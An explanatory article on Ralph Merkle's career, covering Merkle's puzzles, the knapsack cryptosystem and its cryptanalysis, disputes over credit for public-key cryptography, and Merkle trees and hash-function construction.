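# Ralph Merkle: his career in cryptography and molecular nanotechnology

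## What did Merkle devise as a student in 1974, and why was it rejected?

Ralph Merkle is an American computer scientist, born in Berkeley, California, in 1952. In the 1970s he helped to found public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly or sign messages without first sharing a secret key. From the late 1980s he worked mainly on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of products with atom-by-atom control of their structure. According to the Computer History Museum, he took a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1974 and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1979. The online database LittleSis lists him at the computer start-up Elxsi from 1980, the research centre Xerox PARC from 1988, the nanotechnology company Zyvex from 1999 and Georgia Tech, as a professor, from 2003. He returned to California in 2006, and his home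 page now describes him as a senior research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. He began working on cryptography in the autumn of 1974, while still an undergraduate with no background in the subject.

### Keys and one-way functions

Encryption uses a key, a secret number, to turn a readable message into one that looks like noise and to turn it back again. An enemy can know the method of encryption so long as the key stays secret. Cryptographers in 1974 therefore assumed that two correspondents had to hold the same key before they could begin, so somebody had to deliver it. Merkle (1978) suggested in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* that the only safe delivery might be by a trusted courier with a case chained to his wrist. Even then, an enemy might get hold of the key on the way without the correspondents ever finding out.

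The key distribution problem is how two parties who share no secret can agree on a key while someone listens to everything they send. Cryptographers usually call the two parties Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper Eve. Eve reads all the traffic but does not alter it.

Merkle's answer uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Computers protect passwords by storing only the function's output for each one. When a user logs in, the computer runs the entered password through the function and compares the result with the stored output. A thief who copies the file has to guess passwords and run each guess through the function. A hash function is a one-way function that turns input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Two people can use hashes to check in public whether they have the same number. If their hashes match, their numbers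 match, barring a negligible coincidence, but a bystander who saw only the hashes still has to search for the number.

### Guessing until two guesses match

Merkle started by thinking about passwords, according to *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, his slides for a 2005 lecture. A one-way function protects passwords even after an intruder has seen everything on the computer, but encryption keys have no such protection, so their owners need new ones after a break-in. Merkle wondered whether a user at a terminal and the computer could make new keys over the ordinary line while the intruder was still listening.

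He assumed not and tried to prove it. Part of the proof is easy. Suppose Alice behaves deterministically, so that the same starting state and the same incoming messages always give her the same result. Eve knows the starting state from the break-in and hears every message, so she can run a copy of Alice and arrive at the same key. The same goes for Bob, so both of them need random numbers. Once they have them, however, the proof fails, because each party now holds something that has never been sent over the line. In *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, a collection of drafts with an interview from 1995, Merkle (2002) recalled that he found a solution within days of seeing that there was no proof of impossibility.

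Random numbers alone do not distinguish Bob from Eve, because Alice has no more in common with Bob than with Eve. Merkle's solution relied on the possibility that Alice and Bob might pick the same number by chance.

Merkle wrote this up for CS 244, a Berkeley course on computer security taught by Lance Hoffman, under the title *Establishing secure communications between seperate secure sites over insecure communication lines* (the spelling is his). He labelled it "Method 1: Guessing" and opened the discussion with "No, I am not joking." Each side picks keywords at random from an agreed range, runs them through a one-way function and sends the results to the other. If two results match, the keyword that produced them becomes the key. An eavesdropper can see which result matched, but has to try keywords from the range to find the one that produced it.

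In his example, each side processes 1,000 guesses a second for about 10 seconds, making 10,000 guesses a side, and he set the number of possible keywords at 10,000², or 10⁸. Alice has picked 10,000 of the 10⁸ keywords, so any one of Bob's guesses misses all of hers with probability 1 − 10⁻⁴. All 10,000 of his guesses miss with probability (1 − 10⁻⁴) raised to the power 10,000, which is very nearly 1/e, or 37%. The chance of at least one match is therefore about 63%. If both sides guess for 20 seconds instead, there are four times as many pairs of guesses, and the chance of failure drops to e⁻⁴, under 2%.

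Eve, with a machine of the same speed, needs 10⁸/10³ = 10⁵ seconds to try every keyword, a little over a day, though on average she finds the right one halfway through. Merkle pointed out that this short period of secrecy can be extended, because Eve's work rises with the square of the two sides' work. If they spend 100 seconds instead of 10, the link stays secure for about 100 days. If everybody's machines also become ten times faster, it stays secure for about three years.

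### The puzzles

Merkle noted in the proposal that guessing has a practical drawback, since the two sides seem to need enough memory to hold all their guesses. Merkle's puzzles, the version he eventually published, remove this drawback. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, on his website, Merkle treats "Merkle's puzzles" as another name for Method 1, but the two work differently.

A puzzle, in Merkle's sense, is an encrypted message that someone is meant to break. Its maker uses a strong encryption function but picks the key from a small range. Searching through 2¹²⁸ keys is hopeless, but searching through 2³⁰, about a billion, is only tedious. The 1978 paper makes the size of the range proportional to the number of puzzles, N. The steps below treat the two as equal for simplicity.

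1. Alice makes N puzzles. Into each she puts a random identity number, a fresh full-strength key and a constant that everyone knows, and she encrypts the three together under a weak key drawn from only N possibilities.
2. She sends all N puzzles to Bob.
3. Bob picks one at random and throws the others away. He tries one weak key after another until the constant appears in the decrypted text, which tells him that he has the right one. This takes at most N trials.
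4. Bob sends back the identity number he found inside, in the open.
5. Alice knows which full-strength key went with that number. She and Bob now share it.

Eve has seen all the puzzles and the identity number, but the identity numbers are inside the puzzles, so she has to break puzzles at random until she finds the one Bob opened. On average she opens N/2 puzzles at about N/2 trials each, or N²/4 trials; at worst she needs N². Alice has done N encryptions and Bob at most N trials. With N = 10,000, Alice and Bob each do at most 10,000 units of work, while Eve does 25 million on average. Doubling N doubles their work and quadruples hers. Eve could find the right puzzle early by luck, so in a draft from the summer of 1975 Merkle proposed that Bob solve several.

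Alice saves memory because she doesn't have to store the N pairs of identity numbers and full-strength keys, and Bob keeps only one puzzle. She produces each identity number by encrypting the puzzle's position in the list under one secret key, and each full-strength key by encrypting the identity number under a second secret key. When Bob sends back an identity number, she recomputes the full-strength key from it.

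An early version of Merkle's scheme was insecure. In a two-page draft, which he thought was probably from the autumn of 1974, the i-th message is a one-way encryption of K·x + i, where K is the number of messages and x is a number that only Alice can connect with the position i. Bob takes one message, finds its x in at most K trials and sends x back unencrypted. The position i becomes the key. But once Eve sees x, she can test it against each position in turn and find the key in K trials, no more than Bob needed. Merkle crossed the passage out that winter and had Bob send back x and the position together, one-way encrypted under a new public key, so Eve again has to search all K² combinations.

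### An enemy who interferes, and "Method 2"

All of this assumes that Eve only listens. Merkle recognized in the proposal that an enemy who can alter messages could defeat the method by setting up one key with Alice and another with Bob, each of whom would believe they were dealing with the other. He suggested that the two sides compare one-way encrypted versions of their keywords over a line that an enemy might overhear but could not tamper with, such as a radio link. He thought no method would be fully secure if the enemy could freely alter messages on the only available line.

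By 1978 he had made this the centre of his argument. The courier's channel had always had to prevent anyone from reading what it carried or altering it undetected. Merkle kept only the requirement that any alteration be detectable. Alice could then publish her puzzles next to her name in a directory, which would have to be correct but not secret.

The proposal also contains a "Method 2", in which Merkle had much less confidence. One site would convert an ordinary two-way encryption technique, in many small steps, into a form that looked like an incomprehensible one-way technique. It would give the converted version to anyone who wanted a copy and keep the original, which alone could decrypt the results. This is public-key encryption in outline, but Merkle gave no procedure for the conversion. He wrote that he was "unsure as to the actual success of such a program" and added that he was not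 well trained in breaking codes.

### The course and the journal

Hoffman required each student to propose two projects and carry out one. Merkle's other proposal was on data compression, and he admitted in it that he was "not entirely thrilled by the prospect". Hoffman preferred it. Merkle tried again with a two-page plain-language version of his first proposal, which leaves out the method and argues only that two people with no prior arrangement might still be able to communicate securely. Hoffman again showed little interest, and Merkle dropped the course. This is Merkle's account, and in the 1995 interview he said it turned out this way because Hoffman didn't understand the idea. The papers also give some support to a milder reading. The first version buries a very strange claim among asides about distributed networks, and the second gives a sceptical reader no reason to believe it.

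Most of the other Berkeley faculty he approached declined to supervise the work. The exception was Bob Fabry, who read a draft that winter and told him to publish it and "win fame and fortune". Merkle sent the paper to *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. The journal acknowledged the manuscript in a letter dated 15 August 1975 and printed "Received August 1975". Merkle's home page gives 1974 as the year of submission, but that was the year of the course proposal.

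The editor, Susan Graham, sent the manuscript to a cryptographer whose name Merkle never learned. In the report, which Merkle quotes on his website, the referee wrote that the paper was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking" and warned that experience showed it was extremely dangerous to transmit key information in the clear. Merkle was disputing that assumption, but the referee did not address his argument. The referee also objected that the paper did not define the puzzle transformations. This was true, though Merkle reasonably answered that any strong encryption function would do.

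Graham (1975) turned the paper down on 22 October and added objections of her own. She was bothered that it cited no literature, though there was none to cite, and asked whether others had considered the approach and rejected it. She also asked the best question anyone put to Merkle at the time, which was why N² units of work should deter an enemy with substantial resources, when N code-breakers could work in parallel and each do N units of work on one puzzle. An enemy with N machines could indeed recover the key about as fast as Bob found it. The method increases the total work of eavesdropping but not necessarily the time it takes, and at the values of N that people could manage in 1975, that work was modest.

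Merkle kept resubmitting to the same journal because he was sure the idea was sound and reasoned that, once accepted, the paper would carry its original submission date, while a new journal would print a later one. By April 1976 the paper had grown from five pages to 43. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working independently on the problem at Stanford, published a paper in 1976 that made it widely known, and by Merkle's account the last referee found his idea simple and wanted the paper much shorter. Merkle's paper appeared in April 1978. His course proposal was lost until September 2005, when he found it in a box of old folders.

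### How far the method can go

In the 1978 paper Merkle conceded that realistic security would need a large N and therefore substantial resources. Haitner and colleagues (2021) estimated these in *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols*, using speeds of about 5 million hashes a second for an ordinary processor and about 14 trillion for a specialised machine. If Alice and Bob spend one second on ordinary processors, an attacker with the specialised machine breaks the key in less than a second, which illustrates Graham's objection with modern figures. If they use specialised machines for that second, the same attacker needs more than 200,000 years, but Alice has to send Bob over 100 terabytes. Haitner and colleagues also proved that traffic on this scale is unavoidable for protocols that share certain features with Merkle's, such as those in which both sides choose their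 inputs to the hash function uniformly at random. They left open whether every protocol built on hashing needs this much communication.

A further question was whether a cleverer protocol made from the same ingredients could widen the gap between Eve's work and that of Alice and Bob. Merkle conjectured in 1978 that there could be a method in which Eve's work grows exponentially with theirs. Cryptographers believe that later methods come far closer to this than the puzzles do, but those methods rest on algebraic problems such as factoring, whose structure might one day help an attacker break them. Hash functions have less structure to exploit, so a key agreement method that needed only hash functions would be attractive.

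Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, proved that no such protocol can beat the quadratic gap. They modeled the hash function as a "random oracle", a function with random outputs that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. They measured effort only by the number of queries. If Alice and Bob each make at most n queries, an eavesdropper who makes on the order of n² can find the key almost as often as Alice and Bob agree on one, however many messages they exchange.

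Without the oracle, an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can work out from the messages alone whatever Alice and Bob can agree on. Their only advantage over the eavesdropper, Eve, is a query that both have made and she has not. So in the proof, after each message, Eve imagines runs of the protocol that fit everything she has seen and asks the oracle the queries that occur in them. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich had used this strategy in 1989 to show that about n⁶ queries are enough. Barak and Mahmoody designed an Eve that needs fewer. The difference matters in practice, because a protocol that took 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break would be secure enough for many purposes, while 10¹⁸ hashes would occupy the specialised machine above for only about 20 hours. Barak and Mahmoody's theorem does not cover protocols that use further structure, as the algebraic ones do.

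Quantum computers make matters worse for Alice and Bob. Gilles Brassard heard Merkle describe the guessing method in a 2005 lecture and saw at once that it would fail against a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search procedure, finds one item among N² in about N steps, so Eve does no more work than the honest parties. In 2008 Brassard and Louis Salvail showed that the puzzles fail in the same way, and partly repaired the idea. In their scheme the range grows to N³ numbers and Alice sends N hashes. Bob, with a quantum computer, needs to invert any one of the N, which takes him about √(N³/N) = N steps. Eve has to invert the particular one he chose, which takes √(N³) = N^(3/2) steps. In *Key establishment à la Merkle in a quantum world* (2011), Brassard, Høyer and colleagues presented more elaborate quantum protocols that bring Eve's work arbitrarily close to N², at least when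 only queries are counted. They also found protocols that Alice and Bob can run without a quantum computer and that a quantum eavesdropper still needs more than N steps to break.

None of these repairs achieves more than a polynomial gap. In August 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Impossibility of Perfectly Complete Many-Round Key Agreement in the QROM* that none can if the parties exchange classical (non-quantum) messages and always end up with the same key. If Alice and Bob make q quantum queries between them, an eavesdropper needs at most on the order of q⁵ classical queries to find the key. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in a single conversation, and the authors checked and simplified it. For protocols that sometimes fail to produce a shared key, Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues (2026) obtained similar attacks in *Towards the Impossibility of Imperfectly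 Complete Key Agreement in the QROM*, but only under restrictions, for example when one party makes only classical queries and the number of rounds is fixed. The case where agreement may fail and both parties can make unrestricted quantum queries is still open.

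## What did Merkle do at Stanford, and how is the credit for public-key cryptography shared?

### How the three met

Merkle reached Stanford through Peter Blatman, a fellow student at Berkeley. Hoffman, the teacher who had turned down Merkle's proposal, told Whitfield Diffie that Blatman was interested in cryptography. Blatman then began coming to a seminar that Diffie ran with Martin Hellman, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford. In *Interview with Whitfield Diffie* (2002), Diffie told Franco Furger that Blatman was the first to mention Merkle to him, in 1974 or 1975, as someone working on secure communication between people who had never met. Diffie had thought about that problem for years and was convinced that it had no solution. He persuaded Blatman of this, but afterwards he went back to the problem. For that reason, he said, "I think Merkle plays a very critical role."

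In May 1975 Diffie had the idea of splitting the key in two. The owner publishes one half, the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. The other half decrypts the message and stays secret, since nobody can feasibly work it out from the public half. The owner can also create a digital signature by transforming a message with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Diffie had no example of such a system. He and Hellman described the idea in December 1975 in a paper called *Multi-User Cryptographic Techniques* and gave a preprint to Blatman, who passed it to Merkle.

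Merkle wrote to Hellman on 7 February 1976, about three days after the preprint reached him, and enclosed his own manuscript. In the letter, parts of which he read aloud in the 1995 interview, Merkle called his puzzles a partial solution and added, "Now if only we can do better." He also suggested working together, according to *Ralph Merkle*, a draft book chapter that quotes the letter. On 2 April he wrote again to explain how the puzzles could be made into a public-key cryptosystem of the kind Diffie had described.

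He spent that summer with Diffie and Hellman. He had no adviser for this work at Berkeley, and Hellman offered to support him at Stanford. Sources disagree about where he took his master's degree in 1977. The Computer History Museum's biography gives Stanford, while Georgia Tech's gives Berkeley. In an interview for the museum, *Martin Hellman* (2011), Hellman recalls waiting for Merkle to finish the degree at Berkeley before he "kidnapped him". Berkeley is more likely, since Hellman took part in the events he was recalling. Hellman then supervised Merkle's doctorate, though he thought "supervise" was not quite the word.

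### One number each way

By the time Merkle arrived for the summer, Hellman had found a much better way to agree on a key. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, dates the discovery to an early morning in May 1976, when Hellman phoned to explain it. The method, now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means dividing every result by the prime and keeping only the remainder.

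Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime 11 and the base 2. Alice picks a secret exponent, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. Bob picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16 and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. Each then raises the number received to their own secret exponent. Alice gets 5³ = 125 and Bob gets 8⁴ = 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and that is their key. An eavesdropper who knows the prime and base sees only the 8 and the 5 being sent. With numbers this small she can find the exponents by trial, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to do it when the prime is large and well chosen.

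Alice therefore sends one number where the puzzles required N messages. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, estimated that a 200-bit prime would require at most 400 multiplications from each user and about 10³⁰ operations from an eavesdropper. They estimated that puzzles, with traffic limited to one megabit, would require only about 10,000 times as much work from the eavesdropper as from the users. Their estimate for the new method was too optimistic, because mathematicians have since found faster ways to recover the exponents. Users now need much longer primes, but the method still gives much better protection than the puzzles against an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer.

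### The trapdoor knapsack

Diffie's larger idea still had no working example after key exchange, and Merkle set out to build one in the summer of 1976. He started with the knapsack problem, which Diffie had picked out of a textbook as a promising one-way function. Given a list of numbers and a total, the problem is to find which numbers on the list add up to the total. Adding up a chosen selection is easy, but finding the selection from its total is hard in general, because a list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections.

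Some lists are easy, however. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. To make 23 you must use the 14, since the other three come to only 12. That leaves 9, which needs the 7, and the remaining 2 is the first number on the list. Merkle's scheme, the trapdoor knapsack, disguises an easy list as a hard one:

1. Alice keeps the weights 2, 3, 7, 14 private. She also chooses a secret modulus, 31, which is larger than their sum of 26, and a secret multiplier, 17.
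2. She multiplies each weight by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 31. This gives 3, 20, 26, 21, which she publishes.
3. Bob wants to send the four bits 1011. He adds the first, third and fourth public weights and sends the total, 3 + 26 + 21 = 50.
4. Alice multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, because 17 × 11 = 187 leaves a remainder of 1. The product, 550, leaves 23.
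5. No selection of her private weights can exceed 26, so 23 must be the true total of the weights Bob selected. It is 14 + 7 + 2, and she reads off 1011.

In his thesis, *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems* (1979), Merkle recommended at least 100 weights of about 200 bits each, which made a public key of some 20,000 bits. RSA, a rival system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised at MIT in 1977, needed a key of about 600 bits. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, was much slower than the knapsack but far better for signatures. To sign with a knapsack, Alice has to treat the message as a total and find the weights that add up to it, but most totals have no solution. In the small example, the public weights add up to 70 but allow only 16 selections, so Alice cannot sign most of the numbers up to 70. Merkle proposed varying the number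 being signed until one worked.

Merkle's evidence for the system's security concerned knapsack problems in general. He showed how to rewrite the task of breaking DES, the US government's encryption standard, as a knapsack problem with about 10,000 numbers, so anyone with a fast method for every knapsack problem of that size could also break DES. But the lists that Alice publishes are a special kind, and Merkle acknowledged in the thesis that problems using them might be easier to solve than the rest.

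He therefore advised disguising the list repeatedly, with a new modulus and multiplier each time. He gave an example to show that two rounds can produce a list that no single round can. Multiplying 5, 10 and 20 by 17 modulo 47, and the results by 3 modulo 89, gives 25, 87 and 33. A single round that turned 5 into 25 would turn 10 into 50, plus or minus a multiple of the modulus. To get 87, the modulus would have to divide the difference, 37, and since 37 is prime, the modulus would have to be 37. The multiplier would then be 5, which turns 20 into 26, not 33. Merkle thought that two or three rounds were the minimum for a margin of safety and said he would feel comfortable with ten.

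### Two prizes

In 1976 Merkle had offered $100 to anyone who could break the single-round version, and Shamir kept one of his flyers. Kolata reports in *New Code Is Broken* (1982) that Shamir found a method on 20 April 1982 and mailed the flyer back to Merkle with a seven-page summary. In *A Preliminary Report on the Cryptanalysis of Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystems* (1983), Brickell, Davis and Simmons also date the announcement to April. Diffie gives March in his history, but he was writing six years later, whereas Kolata had spoken to Shamir within weeks of the event.

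Shamir saw that an attacker can use any modulus and multiplier, not just Alice's own, that turn the public weights back into an easy list whose sum is smaller than the modulus. In the example, multiplying 3, 20, 26, 21 by 16 modulo 45 gives the easy list 3, 5, 11, 21. The same step turns the intercepted 50 into 35, or 21 + 11 + 3, and the attacker reads 1011. Alice used 11 and 31, a ratio of about 0.355, but any multiplier and modulus with a ratio between 6/17 and 5/14 (roughly 0.353 and 0.357) would also have worked. Shamir turned the search for such a pair into a problem in integer programming, finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, and solved it with a recent algorithm by the Dutch mathematician Hendrik Lenstra.

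Shamir had broken only the special lists, by exploiting the gap that Merkle had pointed out three years earlier. *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem itself, and Lenstra corrected the magazine in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*.

Merkle paid, and he told Dembart (1982), in *Secret math code cracked, posing a problem anew*, that the result was "undeniably a great breakthrough". More attacks followed that summer at the research conference Crypto '82, where Adleman took up a challenge on the first night and solved it on an Apple II. Hellman gave a concession speech for himself and Merkle, who was absent.

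But Shamir's method did not work against repeated disguises, and Merkle offered $1,000 to anyone who could break those. He made the offer in a letter to *Time* on 15 November 1982, according to Roger Schlafly's court motion, posted as *Legal argument invalidates Merkle-Hellman* (1995). Ernie Brickell claimed the money in the summer of 1984, after breaking a knapsack of 100 weights and 40 rounds in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Merkle had said he would feel comfortable with 10 rounds. Diffie had been cautious about writing the scheme off in 1982, but he now conceded that "knapsacks are flat on their back".

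The US National Security Agency (NSA) may have suspected this earlier. Kolata reported persistent rumours that the agency had never thought knapsack codes were secure, and an unnamed source told her that AT&T had dropped plans to use one on the NSA's advice.

### The letter of 1977

The NSA was also unhappy that anyone outside government was publishing on cryptography. In 1977 a man named Meyer wrote from his home in Maryland to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published the main journal in the field and sent it abroad. He warned that exporting papers on cryptography could be a crime punishable by years in prison and a heavy fine. The letter was not official, but Hellman and his colleagues later found out that Meyer worked for the NSA.

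Hellman took the letter to Stanford's general counsel, John Schwartz, whose advice he later described in the museum's interview. Schwartz thought such a broad law would be unconstitutional, but said only a court could settle the question. Stanford would defend Hellman and pay for appeals, but if he lost them all, it could not pay his fine or serve a jail sentence for him.

Two of the group's papers were due to be presented that October at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University, one by Hellman and Merkle and the other by Hellman and Stephen Pohlig, another graduate student. Hellman had wanted the students to present them so that they would get recognition. Schwartz advised against it, because Stanford might not be able to defend students and a case lasting years could ruin a new career. Both students still wanted to present, but they changed their minds about a week later because their parents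 were worried.

Hellman gave both talks himself, with each student standing beside him, and asked the audience to treat the student as the speaker. He thought the students got more attention this way than if they had spoken. Nobody was prosecuted. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, kept seeking a law that would let the government classify such research. Hellman argued that resentful authors would give a hundred talks before they published, and Inman settled for a voluntary system.

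### Who gets the credit?

Public-key cryptography covers several inventions by different people. Of those who published their work, Merkle was the first to solve the key distribution problem, in 1974. Diffie thought of the two-part key and the digital signature in 1975, and Hellman found the first practical key exchange in 1976. Merkle's knapsack system was the first full public-key cryptosystem by any of the three that was efficient enough to use. RSA, which outlasted it, came from MIT.

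Diffie and Hellman acknowledged Merkle in their 1976 paper, saying that he had studied the problem independently and calling his puzzles a partial solution. But his own paper came out 17 months after theirs, and by then most readers had seen the idea credited to others. Diffie told Furger that Merkle's writing was part of the problem, and recalled a draft of about a hundred pages that was very hard to read. In the same interview, he said that Merkle had "the earliest claim" and was the most original person in the story.

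Before Diffie solved the problem, Blatman told him that Merkle was working on it, and Diffie says this prompted him to return to it. But he had been worrying about secure telephone calls between strangers since 1965, and his solution was his own and has nothing in common with Merkle's puzzles.

Hellman has given Merkle more credit than Diffie has. Introducing a reprint of his 1978 article, *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, Hellman (2002) wrote that Merkle had made an "equal contribution" to the invention but had missed the recognition through a quirk of fate. He argued that if the key exchange is named after anyone, it should be called "Diffie-Hellman-Merkle", because it distributes keys in public, a concept Merkle developed. The argument for equal credit is strong, and Hellman had nothing to gain by making it. The argument about the name is weaker, because methods are usually named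 after the people who found them, and Merkle credited this one to Hellman in his own thesis.

In line with Hellman's view, US patent 4,200,770, which covers the key exchange, names Hellman, Diffie and Merkle as inventors. A separate patent, in the names of Hellman and Merkle, describes the knapsack system. Its owners maintained that it covered every public-key system. Schlafly, who was fighting them in court, objected in his 1995 motion that the patent claimed a secret key nobody could feasibly compute, but the only system it described had failed to provide one. Stanford and the inventors earned almost nothing from the patents. According to Hellman, the company that sold RSA called the patents invalid and told Stanford to sue.

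All of these people had predecessors they could not have known about. At GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, James Ellis argued in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a system very like RSA in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson worked out a method closely related to Diffie–Hellman key exchange. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. In 1988, Diffie wrote that the NSA's director had claimed a similar discovery for the agency, but that nobody had ever produced evidence for it. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson preceded even Merkle's course proposal, but the public field grew entirely from the work at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT.

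Most award committees have treated Merkle as one of the inventors. In 1996 he shared the Association for Computing Machinery's Kanellakis Award with Diffie, Hellman and the three inventors of RSA. He received the IEEE's Kobayashi Award in 1999, the RSA Conference's mathematics award in 2000 and a fellowship of the International Association for Cryptologic Research in 2008. In 2010 he, Diffie and Hellman shared the IEEE's Hamming Medal, and in 2011 all three entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame and became fellows of the Computer History Museum. He received the 2020 Levchin Prize for his work on hashing and signatures as well as public-key cryptography.

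The exception is the 2015 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which went to Diffie and Hellman alone. It recognised public-key cryptography, its use in digital signatures and a practical method of key exchange. The last two contributions were theirs, but Hellman had said that public-key cryptography belonged equally to Merkle. Three people could have shared the award, as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did for 2002.

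## How do Merkle trees and Merkle–Damgård hashing work, and where are they used now?

Merkle wrote in his thesis that his next idea, in the summer of 1977, came partly from frustration with using trapdoor knapsacks for signatures. He wanted signatures that needed only a one-way function, which can be built from any good conventional cipher. The function encrypts a block of zeros, using its input as the key. The result is easy to compute, but recovering the input requires finding the key, which ciphers are designed to prevent.

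In *A Certified Digital Signature*, Merkle (1990) pointed out that a signature relying only on an established cipher such as DES could be used immediately, without the years of examination that an untested system requires. Shamir's 1982 attack on Merkle's own knapsack system supported this point.

### Signing one bit at a time

Merkle started from a scheme by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In a note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010), Lamport recalls proposing a solution on the spot when Diffie described the signature problem to him in a Berkeley coffee house around 1975. He calls his solution the first digital signature algorithm, though "not very practical".

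Merkle explained one-time signatures with the example of a stockbroker. Alice wants to be able to sell some shares by telephone. She picks a secret number x, gives the broker y = F(x), where F is a one-way function, and signs a paper contract under which revealing x means "sell". If she later denies giving the order, the broker shows x to a judge, who checks that F(x) equals y and concludes that Alice must have revealed x, since only she knew it.

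To sign a bit that could be either 0 or 1, Alice prepares two secrets, publishes the output of a one-way function for each, and reveals the secret that matches the bit. A message of 100 bits takes 200 secrets, and Alice can hash longer messages down to 100 bits first. But she can use each set of secrets only once. If she signs two messages with the same set, she reveals both secrets wherever the messages differ, and a forger can then choose either bit in those places.

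The drawback is the size of the public keys. At 100 bits per published value, each message uses up a public key of 20,000 bits. Merkle calculated that a user who wanted to accept 1,000 messages from each of 1,000 people would have to store 2.5 gigabytes of public keys, which was not economical in 1979.

He first cut this almost in half. Alice prepares one secret per bit and reveals it only if the bit is 1. A cheat can then turn a 1 into a 0 by pretending the secret never arrived, but cannot turn a 0 into a 1. So Alice also signs a count of the zeros. The message 11010110 has three zeros, so she signs 11010110 followed by 011. If the cheat changes the first bit to 0, the count has to become 100, which requires turning a 0 into a 1.

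Robert Winternitz found a way to shorten signatures further, which Kudelski Security's *Defeating Quantum Algorithms with Hash Functions* (2017) dates to around 1979. Alice applies F to a secret 15 times and publishes the result. To sign a number from 0 to 15, say 9, she reveals the value after nine applications, and Bob checks that six more give the published result. A forger could turn the 9 into a 10 by applying F again, so Alice also signs a check value that falls as the number rises. With hashes of 32 bytes (256 bits), Lamport's signature on a hashed message takes 8,192 bytes and Winternitz's takes 2,144.

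### One root for many keys

Even with smaller keys, Bob has to store one for every message he might receive. Alice could send each public key just before using it, but then an impostor could send a false one. Bob needs a way to check that a key is Alice's without already storing a copy.

Suppose Alice builds a Merkle tree from eight one-time public keys. She hashes each key to get the leaves, a₁ to a₈. She then hashes the leaves in pairs, so that a₁ and a₂ give b₁, a₃ and a₄ give b₂, and so on up to b₄. Hashing b₁ with b₂ gives c₁, and hashing b₃ with b₄ gives c₂. The hash of c₁ and c₂ is the root, the only value Bob has to obtain in advance from a source he trusts to check her keys.

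When Alice signs with her fifth key, she sends Bob the signature, the key and three hashes: a₆, b₄ and c₁. Bob then works upwards:

1. He hashes the key to get a₅.
2. He hashes a₅ with a₆ to get b₃.
3. He hashes b₃ with b₄ to get c₂.
4. He hashes c₁ with c₂ and compares the result with the root he already has.

If they match, the key is Alice's. An impostor could pass off a different fifth key only by finding two different inputs with the same hash somewhere in the tree, which a good hash function makes impractical.

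Doubling the number of keys adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a tree with 2²⁰ leaves, just over a million, contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. All the leaf hashes together would take more than 33 million bytes. A Winternitz signature and the proof together take about 2,800 bytes.

Alice has more to do than Bob, since she must compute the whole tree before she can publish the root. Merkle estimated that this would take an hour for a million messages and 1,000 hours for a billion, at 10 microseconds per encryption. She doesn't have to store the tree, because she can regenerate every secret from one random 200-bit seed, and successive proofs share most of their hashes. The proofs for keys 5 to 8 all use c₁, for example, so she can compute it gradually while using keys 1 to 4. Merkle estimated that a million keys would need 5 or 6 kilobytes of memory.

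He also saw that the leaves could be any data. If every user had a tree, a clearinghouse could make their roots the leaves of a larger tree and distribute a single 100-bit value for authenticating them all. His patent, *Method of providing digital signatures*, filed on 5 September 1979, therefore claims a method for authenticating any item in a list. The paper did not appear until the proceedings of CRYPTO '89, where it was subtitled "That Antique Paper from 1979".

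### Hashing a long message

Both the signatures and the trees need a function that accepts input of any length, but a cipher provides only a small function f with a fixed-size input. Merkle's thesis therefore has a chapter on building the any-length function from f. Garfinkel (2020), in *The Tricky Cryptographic Hash Function*, credits the thesis with the first detailed description of cryptographic hash functions.

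The method, now known as the Merkle–Damgård construction, cuts a message into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, and feeds them through f one at a time:

Hᵢ = f(Hᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)

Merkle–Damgård hashing starts from a fixed value, H₀. Each step compresses the previous result and the next block of the message into an output the same size as the previous result. The last block includes the length of the message, and the output of the last step is the hash.

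The danger is a collision, two different messages with the same hash. Bob could prepare a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same hash, persuade Alice to sign the first, and then claim she signed the second. The construction is attractive because finding a collision in the whole hash also means finding one in f.

To see why, suppose two different messages have the same hash. If their lengths differ, their last blocks differ too, yet f gave the same output for both, which is a collision in f. If their lengths are the same, the inputs to the last step either differ, which is again a collision in f, or are identical. If they are identical, the last blocks match and so do the results of the step before, so the same reasoning applies one step back. Because the messages differ somewhere, working backward must lead to a step where different inputs gave the same output. Designers can therefore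 concentrate on making a small function secure.

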